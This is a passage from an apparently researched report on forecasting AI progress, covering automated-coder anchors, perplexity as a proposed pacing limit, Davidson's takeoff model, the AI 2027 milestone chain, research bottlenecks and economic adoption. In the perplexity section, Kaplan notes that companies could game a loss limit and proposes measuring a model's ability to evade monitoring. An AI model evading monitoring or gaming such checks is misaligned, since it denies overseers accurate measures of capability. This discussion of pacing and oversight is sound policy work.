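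If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still right. It doesn't cancel if the two surveys differ, and the earlier figure is a median from people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. If the earlier uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be nearly five months. Kokotajlo chose five months for a different reason, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

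The threshold of 20 is also partly a judgement. The AI Futures Project's full model gives a median uplift of 32 at AC, but the group expects the true value to be somewhat lower. One reader of the group's post questioned whether any speed-up could serve as a threshold. The reader argued that a tool that only assists programmers is useless to a company that has none, however much faster it makes each programmer. If AI did its part of the coding instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, an uplift of 20 would mean that humans still did 5% of the original work. A company could not fire its engineers if the other 95% were useless without that 5%.

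Someone replied in the comments that uplift works as a proxy because AI is gradually taking on more of the work until it can do all of it. This is plausible, but it makes the threshold an empirical guess about how AI's usefulness as an assistant relates to its ability to work alone. The reader later suggested that the threshold could be wrong in either direction. Managers might hand projects directly to AI long before uplift reached 32, or the best programmers might pass 32 before any manager was ready to do so.

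### Three anchors for the full model

The simple calculation assumes a constant doubling time. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model drops this assumption. It estimates the level of effective compute, or equivalently of ECI, at which AC arrives, then simulates how quickly AI companies reach that level, allowing for changes in computing power and human labour and for AI's own contribution to research.

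The link between capability and coding depends on today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. If difficulty varies widely, AI may automate most tasks long before it can do the last few. The modelled share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always be better at some important tasks, which the group considers unrealistic.

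The group has three ways to estimate the capability level for AC, which it calls anchors:

- **Uplift.** The forecaster enters today's uplift and the doubling time of the extra speed. The model finds a curve that matches both, and the level required for AC follows from that curve. Nobody has to choose an uplift threshold.
- **Time horizon.** The forecaster chooses the horizon that AC requires. The model relates past horizons to effective compute and extends the relationship to that horizon.
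- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer when AC arrives. The model relates revenue to ECI and finds the score that corresponds to this amount.

For revenue, the group fits an exponential curve. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − current ECI) / 15)

At 15 points a year, revenue also grows tenfold every year, so a revenue threshold ten times too high would make the date one year too late. The group expects growth to slow soon, and its median estimate of the current rate is five to seven times a year. At that rate, the same mistake would make the date 14 to 17 months too late.

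Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than capability, including how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers and its profit margins. Readers of the August post added that competition could hold revenue down even as capability rises, and that pilot projects and supplier financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability. Anyone setting a revenue threshold has to estimate all these effects at a future date, with no precedent to go on.

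The model combines the three anchors by taking a weighted linear average of their probabilities, as Epoch AI did with the models in its review. Each forecaster chooses their own weights, and all three give uplift the most weight because its value at AC is less uncertain and its growth seems closer to exponential. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability. According to a reader who copied the numbers from the model's website, uplift has a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast and by itself gives a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the simple calculation's date, probably mostly because the full model's doubling time shortens as AC approaches and AI speeds up research in the meantime.

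The three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. He also used *AI 2027* as a rough scale. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches AC 1.75 years later. If real events move at 75% of its speed, AC arrives after 1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, in mid-2027. At 60%, AC arrives in early 2028.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all the anchors use the same projections of computing power and research progress, and one person chose the thresholds for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

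Lifland and Halstead also adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved the date for AC later to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. In 2025, Lifland had similarly changed the model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and considers the later date more accurate in hindsight. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too high, and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

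Within three months, new evidence suggested that these forecasts had been too conservative. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

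The group then dated a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, by extending several different trends:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
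| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

These dates span more than a year, although they are for the same milestone and come from the same post. The February date is the least secure because it relies on simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and it moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. The other methods may give dates that are too late, since most of them leave out further acceleration from automation.

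### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed another scale, for setting limits on AI development. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Eight days later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggested using perplexity as the measure.

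A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Over a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. At a value of 0.69, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

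*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Anyone converting a forecast for AC or TED-AI to this scale would still have to work out what log-perplexity each milestone requires.

How long it would take to cross this narrow range depends on how fast log-perplexity is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Crossing the range from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one.

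Companies can't directly compare their perplexity values either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. The total loss is 117 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second seems much closer to any fixed limit on perplexity per token. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare such a set fairly easily.

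Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

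These differences are large enough to make dates based on loss alone unreliable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, although their scores were 22 points apart. If Anthropic's points are comparable to Epoch AI's, that gap is almost a year and a half of progress at the August 2026 rate.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a less obvious change, such as a new training objective, was an attempt to cheat. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would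 push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit as one part of a wider agreement, but they think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, AI has already passed the perplexity threshold for that milestone, and forecasters cannot predict when it will arrive by extending the perplexity trend.

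## From partial to full automation

A trend line gives the gap between two thresholds only if the forecaster knows how fast progress will be between them. AI will probably take over more and more of AI research between an early milestone, such as the automated coder (AC), and AI that can do all cognitive work, so the speed should change. Forecasters therefore separately estimate how much research lies between the milestones and how much AI will speed that research up.

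### Davidson's distance from 20% to 100%

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that can "readily" take over 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily take over all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI can readily take over tasks if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. Davidson started at 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

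The model ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do them. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations, 10,000 times the 10³² needed to train AI to do 20% of them.

The evidence for this distance is weak. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a distance of about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from brain size and IQ suggests about two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks require training on projects that take months instead of seconds, the distance could exceed five. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

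To find the speed, he split effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × spending on the largest training run

The growth rates of the factors add together. Davidson assumed investment would surge once AI could automate about 6% of tasks and estimated how fast each factor would then grow without any help from AI. Spending on the largest training run equals total spending on chips multiplied by the run's share of it.

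| Input | Growth after the surge begins |
|---|---|
| Software | Doubles about every 2.2 years |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years, then faster |
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Share used for the largest training run | Triples every year until it reaches a cap |

Together these raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the share reaches its cap. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

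### How a fixed distance takes less time

Those eight years describe a world in which people build ever more capable AI but never put it to work. In Davidson's full model, AI does a growing share of AI research. If it automates a share *x* of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and research effort rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − *x*)

AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that limit, the factor can't exceed

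1 / (1 − *x*)³

Automating half the tasks therefore raises research effort between twofold and eightfold.

In a simplified example, two milestones are four orders of magnitude apart, and people working without AI would need two years for each order of magnitude. AI automates 20% of research during the first, 40% during the second, and so on. The table uses the lower formula and assumes that progress speeds up as much as research effort does.

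| Stage | Research automated | Speed-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold increase | 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 years |
| Second tenfold increase | 40% | 1.67 | 1.2 years |
| Third tenfold increase | 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 years |
| Fourth tenfold increase | 80% | 5 | 0.4 years |
| **Total** | | | **4 years** |

The same distance takes four years instead of eight, or about 1.6 years with the upper formula. A forecaster who assumed the first stage's speed throughout would expect 6.4 years. Early speed-ups save the most time: doubling the speed-up in the first stage saves 0.8 years, while doubling it in the last stage saves only 0.2.

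Davidson's full model adds diminishing returns to research and lets economic growth pay for more chips. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years without AI's help and five years with it.

### What the interval depends on

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, then adjusted the results by judgement. The table gives the interval, in years, from 20% to 100% automation.

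| Estimate | 10% chance within | Median | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI research tasks only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Simulations with lower training requirements, all cognitive tasks | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI research tasks only | 1 | 5 | 25 |

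The simulated intervals cover only the simulations in which AI reaches full automation by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the main simulations. The median is shorter than the five years from the best-guess inputs partly because Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which removed many cases with a long distance between partial and full automation. The interval for AI research is longer because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it may already do most AI research.

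The training requirement for full automation affected the interval most, followed by the distance itself. Lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033 and cut the median interval from 2.9 years to 1.7.

If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a shorter distance between the 20% milestone and full automation makes full automation come later, because AI has less time to help with research before it can do everything. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson found that shortening the interval by two years in this way delayed full automation by three years, which implies that the 20% milestone came five years later. Somebody who is sure of the requirement but learns that the 20% milestone will be five years late should therefore delay their forecast of full automation by only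 three years. If they instead conclude that every stage is harder, they should delay it by more than five. The date of the early milestone isn't enough for the conversion, because the gap depends on why that milestone is early or late.

The dates in Davidson's model are no longer current. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updating the model's inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

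### The chain of milestones behind *AI 2027*

Davidson's main model ends at full automation, though he guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the length of that later period using a chain of milestones. They started from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each new milestone without AI help or extra computing power. They then divided each estimate by the speed-up that AI would provide.

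One milestone in the chain is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the median researcher at the company. All times in the table are medians.

| Interval | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
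| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The speed-up grows during each interval. If it rises exponentially from *M*₁ to *M*₂ as the work advances, and humans alone would need *H* years, then

calendar time = *H* × (1/*M*₁ − 1/*M*₂) / ln(*M*₂/*M*₁)

This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years for the three intervals. The published figure for the first interval is lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Their median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

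More than a century of human research fits into about a year only because the speed-up keeps growing. If it stopped growing at 25x, the second interval would take 19/25 ≈ 0.8 years and the third 95/25 = 3.8 years, so the whole chain would take nearly five years.

The speed-ups are largely guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but that research would still have to wait for experiments to run. They estimated the gains from giving the most valuable project all the computing power, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. Multiplying these gains gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. The same procedure gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They rejected that as too high and used 25, because two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24.

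One of those methods began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. They then estimated that researchers who thought 30 times as fast, with the same chips, would make progress about seven times as fast. Using 20% instead of 40% in the same extrapolation would give a factor of about three.

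The human-only times are also sensitive to small changes. The forecast supposes that people need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. The total has then grown by half. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far again on the scale of ability, so the total has to grow by half twice more:

15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the five years were ten, the result would be 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted forecasters from FutureSearch, whose medians for the first two calendar intervals were longer, at 0.55 years and one year.

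These intervals also assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have delayed the coder too. That argument doesn't apply to a coder that arrives in 2035, so their result doesn't justify adding one year to just any superhuman coder forecast.

### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

The main crux is how quickly research on software becomes harder. Let *r* be the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when the total amount of past research doubles. If the pace of research is proportional to that value, each doubling takes

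2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates without any new chips when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The table shows the time for six doublings, roughly the increase from a speed-up of 25 to one of 2,000, if the first takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% shorter | 9 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 12 months |
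| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 18 months |
| 1 | The same | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 39 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred a value of 4 from their own guesses. They report that Davidson used 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Davidson's estimates are based mainly on how much less computation newer algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected that this measure misses abilities the old algorithms could not have reached with any realistic amount of computation. They may be right, but such gains are much harder to measure, so estimates that include them rely more on intuition.

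### From automated coder to TED-AI and superintelligence

The AI Futures Model replaced the April 2025 chain. Once coding is automated, the remaining human contribution to AI research is research taste. The model simulates how quickly AI acquires this taste, starting from the automated coder's existing level. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, which matters because computing power for experiments is limited, and beyond a certain point faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

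The model uses three estimates to calculate whether better research taste alone could make progress accelerate: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the April 2025 forecast each took about 30% less time. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which it now bases on how fast AI has moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

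Even so, doublings accelerated in 38% of the simulations. Progress in the others doesn't necessarily stall, because the new model lets the company's computing power grow. The model therefore gives less probability than the old forecast to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. In August 2026, Lifland raised the estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves and how far top researchers surpass median ones because of an evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research.

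The step from AI research to TED-AI is much less certain. TED-AI must be able to do 95% of remote jobs, but the model simulates progress in AI research and then translates it into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". If legal or medical work needs training data that research doesn't produce, TED-AI could arrive well after a superhuman AI researcher. The simulated date for TED-AI would then be too early even if the forecast for AI research were right.

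In the August version, the AI Futures Project also simulates the leading company's training run. Earlier versions assumed that better algorithms improved AI's abilities immediately, but a company first has to train a model with them. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Suppose a superhuman researcher finds a better algorithm every week, but each new model takes three months to train. Only four generations of models can then build on one another in a year. The company could shorten its training runs, but each model would improve less.

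The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could increase the computing power available during takeoff. It also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms.

Halstead's caps and minimum, described earlier, are a crude correction for such omissions. He thought automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. If a simulation has a 20-year gap between AC and TED-AI, the cap changes it to two, five, ten or 20 years with equal probability. The six-month minimum allows for delays that nobody has thought of. Lifland and colleagues gave retraining time as an example of a delay the group had missed until recently.

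The caps guarantee at least a 25% chance that TED-AI follows AC within two years, 50% within five years and 75% within ten, regardless of the simulation results. These minimums come from Halstead's choice of caps, and no estimate of how fast factories could expand supports them.

### The case for bottlenecks

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, argued that automating AI research would not set off such rapid progress. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Erdil and Barnett thought *r* was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that research needs. They expected that if *r* began above 1, it would soon fall, and the feedback loop would improve software efficiency less than tenfold. On Davidson's scale, a tenfold gain covers one of the four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation. Most of the rest would have to come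 from more chips and spending, which take years to build up.

A general formula, Amdahl's law, expresses the worry about experiments. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project finishes only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speedup would require coding to take about 80% of the time, unless AI also changed how research is done. They argue that it would, because choosing better experiments makes each hour spent waiting for results more productive. Amdahl's law doesn't limit these gains, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on them.

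Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks down what a 2,500-fold speed-up might involve. Choosing experiments ten times as well and learning five times as much from each would give a factor of 50. Fewer bugs, cheaper runs and smaller experiments would have to supply another factor of 50. Each gain is conceivable on its own, but they multiply to 2,500 only if they all occur together and don't overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rejected estimate of 417 shows how easily multiplying gains like these can produce too high a figure.

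Progress may also depend on data and on abilities that current systems lack. Checking code is much easier than judging whether a research direction is promising, so suitable training data for research are harder to produce. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, yet still expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo also considers continual learning and data efficiency plausible limits, but argues that AI may not need them to automate AI research, because companies could pool what thousands of deployed agents learn and retrain their models often. Faster research might then remove the limits. This argument is more convincing for AI research than for jobs in which each workplace has its own unwritten rules.

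Physical bottlenecks matter more when a milestone covers more kinds of work. Better software can spread through existing data centres in weeks, but new chips have to be manufactured, and automating all labour also requires robots that can do physical work. TED-AI doesn't require those robots, so a forecast for it can be much earlier than a forecast for full automation, even if the forecasters agree about AI research.

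Erdil and Barnett also questioned the order of the milestones. They argued that AI research draws on many abilities, so AI might automate it only after automating much ordinary work. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from wide deployment, noting that research usually accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first, have plenty of data about it, and need few physical skills for it. The early automation of coding supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view of the order, but it doesn't show how far the resulting speed-up goes.

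Epoch AI built some of these doubts into *GATE* (2025), an economic model that extends Davidson's. In this model, investment drives software progress, so more efficient software can't directly make further research faster. By default, software efficiency can improve at most 10,000-fold, compared with 10¹²-fold in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that limit far too low. Although these assumptions slow takeoff, *GATE* still puts AGI in 2034 with median inputs.

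Erdil's own forecasts leave room for both outcomes. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If every such explosion led to full automation by then, the chance in the remaining cases would be

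(50% − 20%) / 80% = 37.5%

Erdil's median for a world without an early explosion would therefore be later than 2040. The overall median already includes a substantial chance of the fast path, so it is too early for a world with strong bottlenecks.

Erdil makes this forecast despite expecting AI in 2027 to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil's median date for automating 99% of remote jobs was about 2063. If full automation includes those jobs, Erdil's date for them is now at least 23 years earlier.

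### Evidence from companies that use AI for research

Companies now use enough AI in their research to test the first part of these models. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from computing power or other causes.

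A twofold increase is hard to reconcile with the view that experiments already prevent AI from speeding up research much. It is less of a problem for Erdil and Barnett's argument about *r*, which allows a large one-off gain that later fades. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because research taste involves deciding what the task should be.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

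Progress stayed steady even though most code was written automatically, as Amdahl's law would predict if writing code was never the main constraint. But AI could still have contributed to the steady index, because progress might have slowed without it if new ideas were becoming harder to find. The company's account has also changed. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

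The two companies may differ in how they use AI, and they measured different things. Even if the speed-up at Anthropic is real, converting it into a date requires one of the models above. If AI's help accounts for all of the twofold increase that METR estimated, and progress rises in proportion to research effort, Davidson's formulas imply that AI has automated between 21% and 50% of research tasks. His median estimate of the time from 20% to full automation of AI research was five years, so the lower figure would put full automation in about 2031 and the higher one earlier.

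## From capability to adoption and economic growth

A date for the full automation of research, or even of all work, is not yet a date for explosive growth. Firms first have to put the AI to work, and its work then has to raise output fast enough:

date of explosive growth = date of capability + adoption delay + growth delay

The adoption delay is the time between AI being able to do the work and AI actually doing it. The growth delay is the time from then until the economy grows by 30% a year, and it is negative if growth reaches that rate before AI has taken over the last tasks. Cotra's growth-based definition of transformative AI leaves out the adoption delay by assuming that people use the AI wherever it is profitable.

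### From work AI could do to work it does

People who expect slow adoption often point to electricity and the personal computer. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes how American factories adopted electric power. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

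The delay was shorter for personal computers. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology then raised annual growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by about 0.65 percentage points.

Adding electricity's full 40-year lag to an AI forecast would count part of the delay twice. That lag starts with a crude, expensive product and includes the decades engineers spent improving it. Most AI milestones describe something closer to a finished product. High-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than human workers, and the definition of TED-AI allows only three months of preparation. Part of the electrical lag therefore corresponds to development that happens before the AI milestone.

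Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will diffuse slowly. They distinguish three stages, which are progress in AI methods, product development, and adoption. In their view, adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a better model brings the capability date forward but shortens the adoption delay much less.

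The usual reply is that sufficiently capable AI could manage its own adoption. A factory owner in 1900 had to find engineers who understood electric motors, but AI that matches top experts at every remote job could redesign a firm's procedures, connect itself to the old databases and train the staff, and it could be copied for each new customer. This would remove much of the delay caused by scarce skills, but less of the delay caused by people who have the right to refuse. For example, AI can prepare an application to a medical regulator in an hour, but the regulator still decides when to approve it.

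Physical work adds another delay. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run the mines, factories and power stations it depends on without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots were about to be everywhere, but six years later they aren't, although he knows of no major breakthrough they still needed.

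Cotra replies that control software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, and suggests extrapolating production once it doubles every year. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double output annually, they will reach a total of 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. That is within Lee's range. Reaching 100 million in ten years would require output to grow about 2.6-fold every year. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about when scaling starts and how many robots are enough than about how long scaling takes.

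AI might reorganise physical work before robots are ready to take it over. Lee accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them at an acceptable cost. But he doubts that AI would have all the unwritten knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everybody in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable.

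Evidence from 2026 shows rapid adoption in some places but no clear effect on the whole economy. Customers' spending on AI is rising several-fold a year, and AI companies now use AI for much of their own coding. The effect on employment is less clear. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2026, the same researchers put the gap at 19%. A Danish study found a fall among young workers similar to the 13% figure, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, a fall confined to young workers in exposed jobs is much narrower than the general replacement of labour in growth models.

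### How much output rises when AI takes over tasks

Economists often model the step from work to growth by treating total output *Y* as a combination of many tasks:

*Y* = (∫ *y*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and *i* ranges continuously from 0 to 1. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a hospital without nurses can't treat any patients, no matter how many diagnoses it can make.

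Suppose that labour is the only input, all tasks are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / ∫ (1/*y*ᵢ) d*i*

At first people do one unit of every task, so output is 1. AI then does half the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, which makes 1/*y*ᵢ zero for that half. If the displaced workers stop working, people still do one unit of each remaining task, so the integral is ½ and output doubles. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, people do two units of each, so the integral is ½ × ½ = ¼ and output quadruples.

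Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the general formulas. If people still do a share *f* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of *f*^(1/ρ) when workers stay where they are and *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ) when they move to those tasks. The table uses both formulas with σ = 0.5 and shows the increases as average yearly growth.

| Tasks automated | Increase if workers don't move | Growth over ten years | Increase if workers move | Growth over ten years | Growth over five years |
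|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 7% | 4-fold | 15% | 32% |
| 75% | 4-fold | 15% | 16-fold | 32% | 74% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% | 100-fold | 58% | 151% |

Automating half the tasks meets a 30% annual growth threshold if it takes five years, but not if it takes ten. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what AI will be able to do and how much richer it will eventually make the world, but disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

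The pace of automation within the period also matters. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of all tasks each year for 20 years and workers always move. Output grows by 11% in the first year and by 23% in the year when automation goes from 50% to 55%. Growth first exceeds 30% in the 13th year, seven years before full automation, so the growth delay is minus seven years. A slower steady pace postpones both 30% growth and full automation but keeps them seven years apart, because growth each year depends on the share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over that year.

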